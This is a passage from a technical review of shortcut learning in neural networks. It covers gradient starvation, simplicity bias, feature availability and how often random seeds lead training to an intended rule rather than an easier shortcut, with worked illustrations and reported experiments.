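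For example, a network with width 1,000 and depth 10 has about ten million weights. If a network with width 10 and depth 2 fits the data, wdWD is only 200,000. The bound is this small because a small network can be placed inside a large one in very many ways. Most of the spare weights can take almost any value, as long as the spare neurons don't affect the small network's neurons. The bound still gets weaker as W grows, so it doesn't contradict the result that guess-and-check can get worse with width.

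Neither side of this dispute can predict whether a network will learn colour or shape. The theorem of Madhow and Wang covers new inputs from the same source as the training data, so it places no limit on errors on blue triangles. If small networks can compute both colour and shape, the theorem applies equally whichever is the correct rule.

The dispute affects what a designer should change when many runs miss the intended rule. If the outcome depends only on each rule's share of the weight settings that fit the training data, a new network design could help more runs reach the intended rule, but a new training method probably wouldn't. If gradient descent also matters, the batch size, the step size and the scale of the starting weights are worth changing too. There is some reason to expect these to matter, because training starts from small weights and follows a particular path, so a rule's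 basin of attraction can be much larger or smaller than its share of the weight settings that fit. Scimeca and colleagues tried to measure such basins directly.

### Gradient starvation

A second group of theories follows that path. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases where a common feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a theory for networks trained with cross-entropy loss.

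At the start of training, the network's errors are large on every example, so every useful feature receives a strong gradient. The feature with the strongest signal grows fastest and soon classifies most examples correctly by itself. The errors on those examples then shrink, and so does the gradient for the weaker features. The weaker features stop growing before they have much effect on the network's answers, even though they predict the label as well as the strongest feature does.

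Learning one feature can greatly reduce the gradient available to another. With two classes, an example's error is 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the network's score in favour of the correct class. If one feature raises m from 0 to 5, the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.0067, and the gradient available to the other feature falls by the same factor, about 75.

Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if making the first stronger would reduce the fully trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and overlap in the examples they help to classify. A feature's strength here combines its size in the network's internal representation with the number of examples that contain it.

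The proof uses a linear approximation that becomes accurate for very wide networks, and a penalty on large weights. Under these assumptions, the loss has only one lowest point. At infinite width, the approximation is also the same for every random start. All runs therefore end with the same balance of features, so training again from new seeds would not help a designer who wanted the weaker feature.

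In one experiment, a small change to the data caused starvation in an ordinary network with 500 hidden neurons. The researchers first arranged points from two classes on a plane so that a straight line could not quite separate them, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the points slightly, leaving a narrow straight gap between the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and adding several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on large output scores did, because it stopped the network from becoming very confident based on one feature.

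### How large a head start the weaker feature needs

The seed can affect which rule training reaches in models where features start with different weights and grow from them. The following example uses invented numbers to show how large this effect can be.

Suppose a model has two features, and the signal from each passes through one weight in the first layer and one in the second. The product of these two weights is the feature's effective weight, u. If the layers are balanced, meaning that a feature's two weights start out equal, gradient descent with very small steps keeps them equal. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so u grows at a rate proportional to its own size. While the errors are still close to their initial values,

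du/dt = s·u, which gives u(t) = u(0)·eˢᵗ,

where s is the strength of the feature. Suppose a feature can explain all the labels once its effective weight reaches 1, and that growth then stops for both features. The time a feature needs is ln(1/u(0))/s, and whichever needs less time determines the rule.

Suppose feature 1 is twice as strong as feature 2 and its weight starts at 0.0001. If feature 2's weight also starts at 0.0001, it has only reached 0.01 when feature 1's weight reaches 1. For feature 2's weight to reach 1 first, it has to start above 0.01, a hundred times the starting weight of feature 1. The table shows how the required head start depends on the difference in strength.

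| Strength of feature 1 relative to feature 2 | Feature 2 must start above | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | none |
| 1.1 | 0.00023 | 2.3 times |
| 1.5 | 0.0022 | 22 times |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 times |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1,000 times |

When two features are equally strong, the one that starts with the larger weight is learned first, so the random seed determines which rule training reaches. If both starting weights come from the same distribution, each feature determines the rule in half of all runs.

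When the features differ in strength, the hit rate depends on how widely the starting weights vary. Suppose each layer's weight is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, which makes a typical effective weight about 0.0001. A feature half as strong as its rival is then learned first in about 0.8% of runs, nearly always because the rival started very close to zero. A designer would need about 375 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Making the starting weights ten times smaller lowers the hit rate about tenfold, because both features have further to grow and the stronger one has more time to pull ahead.

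Making the network wider can nearly eliminate even this small chance. If each feature's effective weight is the average of ten such products instead of one, a single unlucky draw hardly affects the average. The weaker feature's chance falls from 0.8% to about one in 10¹⁶. Real networks are more complicated, since their neurons respond to mixtures of features and interact during training. But the example shows how a network with many random starting weights can still learn the same feature every time.

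### A theorem in which nearly every seed gives the simpler rule

Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for a network with one hidden layer. It concerns simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to use the simplest feature that predicts the label. They count a feature as simpler if a classifier needs fewer straight pieces to predict the label from that feature alone.

For the theorem, Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which each input is a list of d numbers and either of the first two determines the label. The first number is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, so a single threshold separates the classes. The second number is 1 or −1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. This is a 3-slab feature because its values form three regions with alternating labels, so a classifier needs two thresholds to use it. The other d − 2 numbers are random noise.

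The network has k hidden neurons with ReLU activations, which pass on positive signals unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Its first-layer weights start at small random values, and its second layer stays fixed. The theorem guarantees that, given enough examples, the network classifies new data almost perfectly after a constant number of gradient steps, and that every hidden neuron then has a weight of about 2/√k on the linear feature. The weight on the 3-slab feature stays close to its small starting value and ends up smaller than the linear weight by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of values in each input. For inputs of 10,000 values, that factor is about 100.

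This happens because the 3-slab feature gets almost no gradient at the start of training. Positive examples whose second number is 1 push a neuron's weight on that number in one direction, and those with −1 push it in the other. There are about equally many of each, so the pushes nearly cancel. Negative examples have a zero there, so they don't push the weight at all. For the linear feature, every example that activates the neuron pushes the weight the same way. The network could use the 3-slab feature if some neurons specialised in 1 and others in −1, but it fits the labels with the linear feature before that can happen. The result holds even if the linear feature separates the classes by a much narrower gap.

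The theorem holds with probability greater than 1 − 1/poly(d), where poly(d) is some polynomial in the number of inputs, d. This probability is over both the random starting weights and the random training examples, so a designer who wanted the linear rule would very likely get it in a single run. The hit rate for the 3-slab rule, averaged over training sets, is below 1/poly(d).

The theorem gives an upper limit of 1/poly(d) on the hit rate but doesn't specify the polynomial. If it were d², the hit rate for inputs of 1,000 numbers would be at most one in a million, and it could be far lower or even zero. The limit applies only when d is large, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate for a particular small network. But it does show that a new random initialisation doesn't give every rule a fair chance of being learned.

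Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the result to a much broader class of data. The features must be independent of one another once the label is known, and exactly one of them must separate the classes with a single threshold. Any number of other features can also determine the label but need a more complicated boundary. They proved that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends up depending only on the single-threshold feature, provided that training converges and some technical conditions hold.

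Their theorem allows no chance of failure from an unlucky draw of starting weights, because an infinitely wide network contains every possible starting neuron in fixed proportions, which makes every seed give the same start. Increasing the number of complex features doesn't help either, which matters to a designer who hopes that one of many intended cues will prevail over a single shortcut.

### Data on which the seed decides

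Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that averaging several networks that differ only in their seeds improves accuracy because many kinds of data are "multi-view", meaning each class has several features and most examples show all of them. A car, for instance, can be recognisable from its wheels, headlights or windows.

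Their simplest case has two classes with two features each. 80% of examples contain both features of the correct class, and the other 20% contain only one, with each equally likely to be missing. A network quickly learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training examples. Those examples then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, as in gradient starvation. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the other feature of each class, so it memorises those examples using irrelevant noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data.

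The network learns one feature or the other with equal probability, depending on its random starting weights. Allen-Zhu and Li proved a general version of this result for a two-layer network and many classes. Nearly all runs reach almost the same test accuracy, although they learn different features. Averaging the outputs of a fairly small number of runs removes nearly all of the remaining errors, because together the runs cover every feature.

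If the intended rule uses one particular feature in one class, half of all runs learn it, so a few runs will probably include one that does. If the rule specifies a feature for every class and the choices are independent across classes, the chance that a run learns the whole rule is 1/2ᵏ for k classes. That is 25% for two classes, about 0.1% for ten and about one in 10³⁰ for a hundred. Yet twelve runs are enough to have at least a 95% chance that all 200 features in a hundred-class problem appear in at least one network each. Repeated runs can therefore find every intended feature without producing a network that combines them.

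This theory differs from the theorem of Shah and colleagues mainly in assuming that the competing features are of the same kind. In multi-view data, a single neuron can detect either feature by responding to one pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li call such features symmetric, and contrast them with asymmetric ones, where a training setting such as the step size can decide which is learned. A linear feature and a 3-slab feature are asymmetric because the gradient for the linear feature is strong from the start, while the gradient for the 3-slab feature nearly cancels.

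The symmetry doesn't have to be exact. Allen-Zhu and Li allow one feature to be consistently stronger than the other, and prove that the random start can still lead the network to learn the weaker one first. This seems to conflict with the earlier illustration, where a feature half as strong needed a hundredfold head start. Their activation function, a smoothed ReLU that is very flat near zero, probably explains the difference. In their main setting, its output for a weak signal is proportional to the signal's fourth power, so a small weight grows at a rate roughly proportional to its cube.

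In the illustration, this changes the growth equation from du/dt = s·u to du/dt = s·u³. A small initial lead now has a much larger effect, because a weight that is twice as large grows eight times as fast. A feature half as strong as its rival needs to start only about 41% higher to get there first. With the same random starting weights, its hit rate rises from 0.8% to about 45%. A seemingly minor choice in the network can therefore matter as much as the difference in strength between the features.

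Which theory applies to a given task is partly an empirical question. Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of multi-view structure in a standard set of small photographs with 100 classes. They took the internal signals from a middle layer of a trained network and trained new networks on only part of them. In one large network, using an eighth of the signals reduced accuracy only from 81.2% to 80.1%, so much of the information is evidently available in more than one place. This shows that several features are sufficient, but not that they are equally easy to learn. Colour and shape could each be sufficient yet differ in difficulty as much as a linear feature and a 3-slab one.

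### Features that are easier to extract

Simplicity, as Shah and colleagues define it, is only one way features can differ. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. A feature is more available if it appears repeatedly or on a larger scale in the input. In a picture, for example, a large object is more available than a small one. Colour may similarly be more available than shape because it fills the whole object, while much of the information about shape is at the edges.

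Their theory approximates a very wide two-layer network by a kernel, a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are. They then ask how sensitive the trained network is to rescaling each feature. With linear activations, availability makes no difference. With ReLU activations, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's availability and μ measures its predictivity. If two features are equally predictive, the network is more sensitive to the more available one.

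The formula also shows how availability can outweigh predictivity. Suppose the intended feature gives the correct label 90% of the time, which corresponds to a μ of about 1.28. A shortcut that is twice as available needs a μ of only 0.64 to match it, which corresponds to being correct about 74% of the time. In this model, a network can therefore rely more on such a shortcut than on the intended feature even if the shortcut is correct only 75% of the time.

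These numbers are better evidence for the direction of the preference than for its size. Hermann and colleagues had to replace the ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation and assume that examples of the same class vary little. Even then, the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the theory alone doesn't establish that the effect is large. As in the other theories of very wide networks, the kernel is the same for every seed, so repeated runs would all have the same preference.

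### Randomness during training

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* examines how the randomness of training on small batches of examples affects which rule a network learns. It treats each training example as a player in a game. The player's strategy is to improve either the part of the network that detects the shortcut or the part that detects the core feature, which always matches the correct label. A strategy does well if it agrees with the overall direction of training, so the more common strategy tends to spread.

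Occasional random changes of strategy can tip the population from one state to the other. The paper's main theorems compare the states that last longest under such changes. Training on all examples at once favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the core feature. The experiments fit this account. On handwritten digits whose colour also indicated the class, networks learned colour early and the digits later. Smaller batches reduced their reliance on colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it.

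If this holds more widely, a designer could raise the hit rate by changing the batch size, without any new labels. But the theory assumes that separate parts of the network for the shortcut and the core feature form early in training, whereas gradient starvation may prevent the core feature's part from forming at all. The theory also uses squared error as the loss instead of cross-entropy. And it is unclear what would favour the core feature when the shortcut never fails in training, as in the coloured shapes, because random batches then contain no examples on which the core feature does better.

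## Experiments where several features predict the label equally well

The theories differ on whether the seed matters. Researchers can test this with training sets in which several features each predict the label perfectly, so that any preference among the features must come from the network and its training. In most of these experiments, the network relies on the same feature in nearly every run, usually the one that is easiest to extract. Runs settle on different features mainly when those features are equally easy to extract.

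### One simple feature against many complex ones

Shah and colleagues produced the most extreme results. Each input in their main dataset starts as a list of 50 numbers, each of which predicts the label by itself. One is a linear feature, and the other 49 are 5-slab features, which resemble the 3-slab feature in their theorem but need four thresholds instead of two. A random rotation then mixes the 50 numbers, so no feature corresponds to a single input position.

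They scrambled some of these features across the test examples and computed a score that is 1 if the network ranks every positive example above every negative one, and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random. Scrambling the linear feature reduced the score to 0.50. Scrambling all 49 slab features left it at 1.00 and barely changed the network's raw outputs, so the slab features contributed essentially nothing to its confidence.

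Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all gave this result, as did a network with 2,000 hidden neurons trained on one linear feature and 249 slab features. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy using the slab features, so the slab features were not too hard to learn.

The researchers then built a version with images, each joining a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class showed a zero and a car, and the other showed a one and a truck. Four standard image networks scored between 0.50 and 0.52 when the digits were scrambled, and 1.00 when the photographs were scrambled instead. The comparison was slightly uneven, because one of the networks, GoogLeNet, reached only 95.4% accuracy at telling the cars from the trucks without any digits. Two other pairings of digits and photographs gave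 the same result.

Changing the setup didn't help here, though it had seemed more promising than changing the seed. Shah and colleagues combined four activation functions with three training algorithms on two datasets. In all 24 combinations, the score with the simplest feature scrambled was between 0.495 and 0.502. They also tried two standard ways of drawing the starting weights, at scales from a tenth to ten times the usual size, and the score stayed between 0.49 and 0.51. All these setups failed in the same way, so a designer would have gained nothing by spreading runs across them.

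### Colour, scale, shape and orientation

Scimeca and colleagues used images of coloured shapes, which are closer to ordinary images. In their main experiment, there were three classes, and colour, scale, shape and orientation each predicted the class perfectly. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a Transformer for images (Vision Transformer), each from ten random initialisations.

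On a test set with equal numbers of every feature combination, all three architectures scored close to 100% when colour was treated as the correct label. The fully connected network and the Vision Transformer scored one third when any other feature was treated as the label, as networks that used only colour would. ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order.

When the researchers made colour uninformative, the networks relied on scale instead, and the order of the remaining features did not change. A designer who wanted the networks to classify by shape would therefore have had to deal with two shortcuts, colour and scale.

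The pattern was milder on photographs of faces, where age, gender and ethnicity all predicted one of two classes. Networks of all three designs relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but none of these features dominated as colour had, and none fully explained the networks' 100% accuracy on pictures like those in training. This suggests that the networks also used something the researchers had not labelled, so a designer's list of candidate rules for natural data may omit the rule a network learns.

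### What ten seeds can exclude

An average can obscure one unusual run, but if one network had used only shape on the coloured shapes and the other nine only colour, the average colour accuracy would have fallen from 100% to about 93%, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Scimeca and colleagues found averages near 100% and little variation, so probably none of the ten runs of any network design learned the shape rule.

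Ten misses put the upper limit on a design's hit rate at 26%. If the three designs shared one hit rate, their thirty misses together would lower that limit to 9.5%. But different designs may not share a hit rate, as a digit experiment in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* illustrates. Each digit's strokes had a texture that indicated its class. After training on pictures whose texture always matched the digit, a small convolutional network followed the texture on 90.1% of pictures where the two conflicted and the digit on 3.2%. A small attention-based network followed the texture on 40.1% and the digit on 48.0%.

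Ten seeds are enough to reject the hypothesis that colour and shape are equally likely, since all ten runs would then produce colour networks only about one time in a thousand. They are too few to distinguish a 1% chance of a shape network from no chance, because at 1%, ten runs would produce no shape networks about 90% of the time. A designer who can do a thousand runs would get about ten shape networks if the chance is 1% and none if it is zero.

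The spread between runs can indicate how rare a shape-based network is only if reliance on shape varies smoothly from run to run. Suppose ten networks scored 40% on average when marked by shape, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A score of 100% would be thirty standard deviations away, which would seem impossible if the variation were smooth. But if each run learns either one rule or another, a small spread among colour networks doesn't indicate how often a run learns shape instead.

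Scimeca and colleagues found some evidence that the boundary between rules is sharp. They took pairs of trained networks that followed different features and looked for a path between their weights along which the training loss stayed near zero. The networks along such a path generally followed one feature and then switched once to the other, with only a short stretch where they mixed the two. Ten similar networks that all follow colour therefore don't rule out an occasional network that follows a different feature.

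### Measuring the basins of attraction

Counting runs is one way to estimate how often training reaches a rule. Scimeca and colleagues also tried to measure the basins of attraction directly. For each feature, they first trained a ResNet20 on every combination of features, labelled by that feature alone, so that the network followed it reliably. They then added a random change to the network's weights and trained it for 50 passes on the ambiguous pictures. They took the size of the basin to be the smallest change after which the retrained network no longer followed its original feature.

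Networks that began near a colour solution returned to colour even after large changes. Those that began near a shape, scale or orientation solution increasingly became colour networks as the changes grew. The table compares the order of the basins with the order in which ordinary training favoured the features, and gives the number of weights in the smallest network that could learn each feature with less than 1% training error.

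| Feature | Place in ordinary training | Place by basin size | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | more than 273,000 |

Colour ranked first and orientation last in both basin size and use by networks, but shape had a larger basin than scale even though networks used shape less. One reason may be that distance is a poor guide to probability when there are many weights. With 270,000 weights, a ball whose radius is 1% smaller than another's has less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of its volume. The hit rate depends on how often ordinary starting weights fall inside a basin, and those weights may be far from the solution around which the researchers measured. Their result supports the view that colour has the largest basin, but we can't convert it into a hit rate.

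Shah and colleagues tested the same idea by starting from a network that already used the complex features. They trained a network to use 7-slab features, blended its weights with random ones, and continued training on data that also contained a linear feature. When the slab network made up half of the blend or less, the final network used only the linear feature. With a larger share, it still relied partly on the slab features. Even the unblended slab network also began to use the linear feature, possibly because its training loss was not yet zero. Starting near the intended rule may therefore not be enough to keep a network using only that rule, unless its training loss is already close to zero.

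*Early Cue Precision* includes a more realistic version of this test, in which networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs covered by a faint texture. At first the texture matched the class only 10% of the time, which is chance with ten classes. When the texture and object conflicted, the networks classified 30.5% of pictures by the object. They then trained on pictures in which the texture reliably indicated the class. After one pass, the share of conflicting pictures classified by the object fell to 4.7%. After 48 passes, all six runs (three seeds for each of two designs) classified every conflicting picture by its texture. The networks were still making many mistakes when the texture became useful, so using it could greatly reduce their errors.

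### What makes a feature easy

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order of preference by complexity, using the number of weights needed as a rough substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. The two orders match exactly, but a random ordering of four features would match one time in 24, so this is moderate evidence. The weight counts are useful for ranking features but not for estimating hit rates, because they can't supply the missing values in the formula of Valle Pérez and colleagues. If each weight counted as one bit and the constant a were 1, the limit for shape would be about 10⁴⁹³⁷ times lower than the limit for colour, and nobody could test that prediction.

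Researchers can also rank features by how easily they can be read from an untrained network. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They fed the pictures to networks with random weights and trained a linear classifier to read each feature from the networks' internal signals. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

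They then trained networks on labels that two features predicted perfectly. After training, colour was easier to decode from the networks than shape, and shape was easier than texture. This was the same order as in the untrained networks, and it held in both network designs they tested. The harder-to-decode feature in a pair sometimes became even harder to decode than before training, although it predicted every label.

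Colour can be easier to read than shape from two random networks even though their weights differ, which helps explain why a new seed often changes so little. A designer could check which feature is easier to read before starting hundreds of runs, since testing an untrained network takes very little compute.

The features that are easiest to read from a network are not always the ones it uses. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to predict an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in their internal signals, on average over ten seeds. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The bias shifted or even reversed in some combinations of network,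 training algorithm and task. A network may therefore use shape even if its internal signals for shape are weak.

Networks trained on harder features also represent pictures less consistently from run to run. Hermann and Lampinen recorded how differently each network responded to every pair of pictures, then correlated these differences between runs. The average correlation was 0.624 for networks trained to recognise shape and 0.408 for those trained to recognise texture, the harder feature. Only one feature predicted the label in these experiments, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the runs learned different rules. If the intended feature is hard, an internal pattern that identifies one successful run may be missing from another.

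The features in all these comparisons differ in several ways at once. Hermann and colleagues isolated availability by changing only how large a feature was in the input. They generated pairs of features that each predicted the label 90% of the time, multiplied one by a constant, and combined both into a list of 100 numbers. Networks with nonlinear activations relied more on the enlarged feature than the best possible classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, while linear networks showed little of it. When the enlarged feature was 64 times as large as the other, networks still relied on it too much even though it predicted the label only 85% of the time.

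They repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each object gave information about the label. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, relied more on whichever object was larger. Because both objects carried the same kind of information, this is good evidence that availability itself affects which feature a network relies on. The experiment is less useful for estimating hit rates, since the published results are averages over ten runs. An average halfway between two features could come from ten networks that each use both features, or from some networks that use only one and others that use only the other.

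*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* measures something similar in coloured handwritten digits. Differences between the two colours accounted for 25.43% of the variation in the raw pixels, and the two strongest patterns mostly reflected colour. The paper argues that networks learn such high-variance features first.

### When the features are equally easy

If networks rely on whichever feature is easiest to extract, then the random seed should determine which one they use when several are equally easy. Shah and colleagues tested this with a dataset containing only 5-slab features. Separately trained networks relied on different features, as Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of multi-view data would suggest. However, the training set was deliberately small and each network reached only about 75% accuracy on new data, so it isn't clear that each had learned a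 single rule.

Even in this favourable case, the hit rate depends on the number of competing features. If there are 50, and each run relies on one of them, with all 50 equally likely, the hit rate for a particular feature is 2%. A designer then needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of at least one hit. With two equally likely features, five runs would be enough.

Few designers can expect their features to be as well matched as the circle and square, which differed only in shape and size. Making one larger was enough to make models rely on it more. If the training data allow it, a designer could use this effect by making the intended feature larger or the shortcut fainter.

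### When the shortcut is less reliable

A few exceptions to the shortcut may not be enough to make networks learn the intended rule. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature only 95% accurate, while each of forty-nine 7-slab features remained perfect. They trained fully connected networks of six sizes and tried 180 combinations of training settings for each size. The best networks scored 94 to 95% on new data, and scrambling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. These networks reached 98% or more on the training data, so they had memorised most of the exceptions.

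Hermann and Lampinen found a similar effect with lists of 32 binary numbers. Half of each list carried an easy feature, which a linear classifier could read, and the other half carried a hard one. The hard feature was always 90% accurate, but networks relied more on the easy feature even when it was only 80% accurate. These networks had only 256 training examples, and later work suggests that the amount of data is crucial.

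Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, reports more than 50,000 training runs that varied reliability, difficulty and the amount of data separately. Each feature was a string of bits, and its value depended on whether a hidden half of those bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings were harder to learn. In one experiment, an 8-bit feature was 85% accurate, and a second feature varied from 6 to 12 bits and from 50% to 100% accuracy. With at least 80,000 examples, both a Transformer and a standard fully connected network learned to use the more accurate feature in every case.

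This is a partial counter-example to the results of Shah and colleagues, since models do not always rely on the easier feature when it is less accurate. But the two features never had the same accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when both predict the label equally well.

Results were also worse with more shortcuts. Paren combined five easy features, each 60% accurate, with one harder feature that was always correct. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the correct feature once it had 10 or more bits, except where the shortcuts were only 2 bits long. With unlimited new examples, the fully connected network did better, but the Transformer often did worse. The Transformer was generally more sensitive to difficulty, but it also had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so the difference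 can't be attributed to design alone.

A theory from earlier the same year explains why the amount of data matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. Describing a rule takes a fixed number of bits, L. Recording each label once the rule has made its prediction takes another c bits on average. With N examples the total is L + Nc, and the theory predicts that a network will learn the rule with the lowest total.

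If shape has the higher fixed cost and the lower cost per example, the switch from colour to shape comes at

N = (L_shape − L_colour) / (c_colour − c_shape).

Suppose shape takes 5,000 more bits to describe than colour. If colour needs an extra 0.1 bits per example to encode the labels, the switch from colour to shape comes at 50,000 examples. If it needs an extra 0.01 bits, the switch comes at 500,000. When the two features predict the labels equally well, colour takes no extra bits per example, so no amount of data produces a switch.

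Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with misleading colours. They estimated the fixed costs from how quickly networks learned each feature alone, then trained new networks on datasets of different sizes. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all experiments. The networks switched between features gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

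More data can also move networks away from the intended rule. In another experiment, the images carried small watermarks that were more informative than the digits but took many examples to memorise. Networks relied most on the digits with a moderate amount of data, then shifted to the watermarks as the dataset grew. If the intended rule and the shortcut do not fit the data equally well, a designer whose runs all fail to learn the intended rule should therefore consider changing the size of the dataset before trying more seeds.

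### Whether real features behave like artificial ones

The most extreme results come from artificial data. Morwani and colleagues point out that earlier work used partly artificial datasets because researchers have no general, rigorous definition of a feature. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) raises the related objection that earlier measures of simplicity bias all rely on carefully controlled data. Images that join a digit to a photograph are convenient because an experimenter can scramble one half and leave the other intact, but few real images can be split this way.

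*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also questions the result on the joined images. It ranks networks' internal components, treats the top ranks as the most important features, and finds that networks do generally attend to the photographs. This need not contradict Shah and colleagues' finding that scrambling the photographs left the predictions unchanged, because a network can hold information about a photograph without using it to choose an answer. The networks of Lampinen and colleagues similarly represented features out of proportion to their use.

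Networks trained on more natural data tend to rely only partly on the easier feature. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to recognise types of bird in front of land or water. The bird indicated the correct label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where the bird and background conflicted fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Accuracy on those pictures improved when they made the bird larger or removed patches or colour from the background. Networks trained on photographs of faces also relied too heavily on smiling, which was the shortcut in that data.

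*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) looked for shortcuts in real-world datasets by inspecting trained networks' predictions. For each dataset, it defined a "shortcut label" that matched the network's behaviour better than the correct label did. This match is expected, because the search started from the predictions. More informatively, the shortcut labels were less predictive than the correct ones but more available, by a measure based on how a network responds to training.

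The hit rate is harder to define when a network relies only partly on the intended feature. A coloured-shape network that follows colour on every conflicting picture is clearly a miss. A bird classifier that uses both the bird and the background may be right on most conflicting pictures and wrong on the rest. Whether it counts as a hit depends on how many errors the designer will accept, so the same runs can have a high hit rate under one standard and a hit rate of zero under a stricter one.

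## How often each rule appears in hundreds or thousands of runs

If only 1% of runs learn the intended rule, it takes hundreds of runs to measure that rate, and most experiments are much smaller. A few researchers have trained that many networks on artificial tasks, where each run takes little compute and every network is easy to check. The share of runs that learned the intended rule ranged from below 1% to nearly 100%. Even at the lower rates, a few hundred runs would often be enough to produce at least one network that learned it, but changing the training data, the network or the length of training could greatly reduce that number.

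### Composed lookup tables

In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) trained 50,000 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. The task used lookup tables that turn each string of three bits into another. For example, table g turns 000 into 010 and table c turns 010 into 101, so applying g and then c to 000 gives 101. The networks first learned eight tables, then the 64 ways of applying one table after another. For each of these 64 combinations, the researchers left two of the eight possible inputs out of training.

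A network can fit the training examples by working through the two tables in order, or by memorising each sequence as if it were a separate table. Only the first method reliably gives the right answers for the 128 inputs left out of training.

About 2% of the networks got more than 80% of those inputs right, and 0.75%, or about 375 networks, got more than 90% right. For a 95% chance of at least one network above 90%, a designer needs 398 runs, compared with about 149 for one above 80%. The average network scored 19.6%, compared with 4.6% for networks trained with meaningless task codes, so most runs seem to have learned part of the rule.

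The networks were complex enough for the task, since a smaller network of the same type scored 96% when the researchers also taught it what to hold in its memory at each step. Training mattered too, because none of the networks they tested with random, untrained weights did better than chance.

Fewer networks scored above 90% when they learned the separate tables first. When Liška and colleagues trained 7,000 networks only on the two-table sequences, 5.55% scored above 90%, which reduces the number of runs needed from 398 to 53.

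Even the best networks learned only part of what a designer might want. Replacing the codes for the two-table sequences with arbitrary ones, so that "db" might mean tables a and h, hardly changed the results across 5,000 runs. The successful networks apparently memorised what each code stood for, rather than treating it as an instruction to apply one table and then another. They also did poorly on sequences of tables that never appeared in training. If the intended rule includes following the code as an instruction, the true success rate may be close to zero.

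### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "do" or "don't", to the front. The correct rule depends on sentence structure and moves the main clause's auxiliary, so "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" becomes "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" A simpler rule uses only word order and moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

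In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks on questions for which both rules give the same answer, then tested them on sentences like the one about zebras. A score of 1 means a network always began the question with the main auxiliary, and a score near 0 means it nearly always began with the first auxiliary in the sentence. The table gives each design's median score over 100 random initialisations. GRUs and LSTMs are recurrent networks with gates that control what the memory keeps, and attention lets a network look back at earlier words.

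| Network | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | failed the ordinary test | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The typical LSTM nearly always followed word order, whichever kind of attention it had. The ON-LSTM, a variant designed to favour nested structure, did too, with a median of 0.05. A network built around each sentence's correct grammatical tree, which the researchers supplied, had a median of 0.99.

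Small design details could matter a great deal. The values in a GRU's memory stay between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's can grow without limit, which may make it easier for the LSTM to count positions. When McCoy and colleagues limited the LSTM's values, its median with attention by position rose from 0.05 to 0.43. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its median from 0.78 to 0.54.

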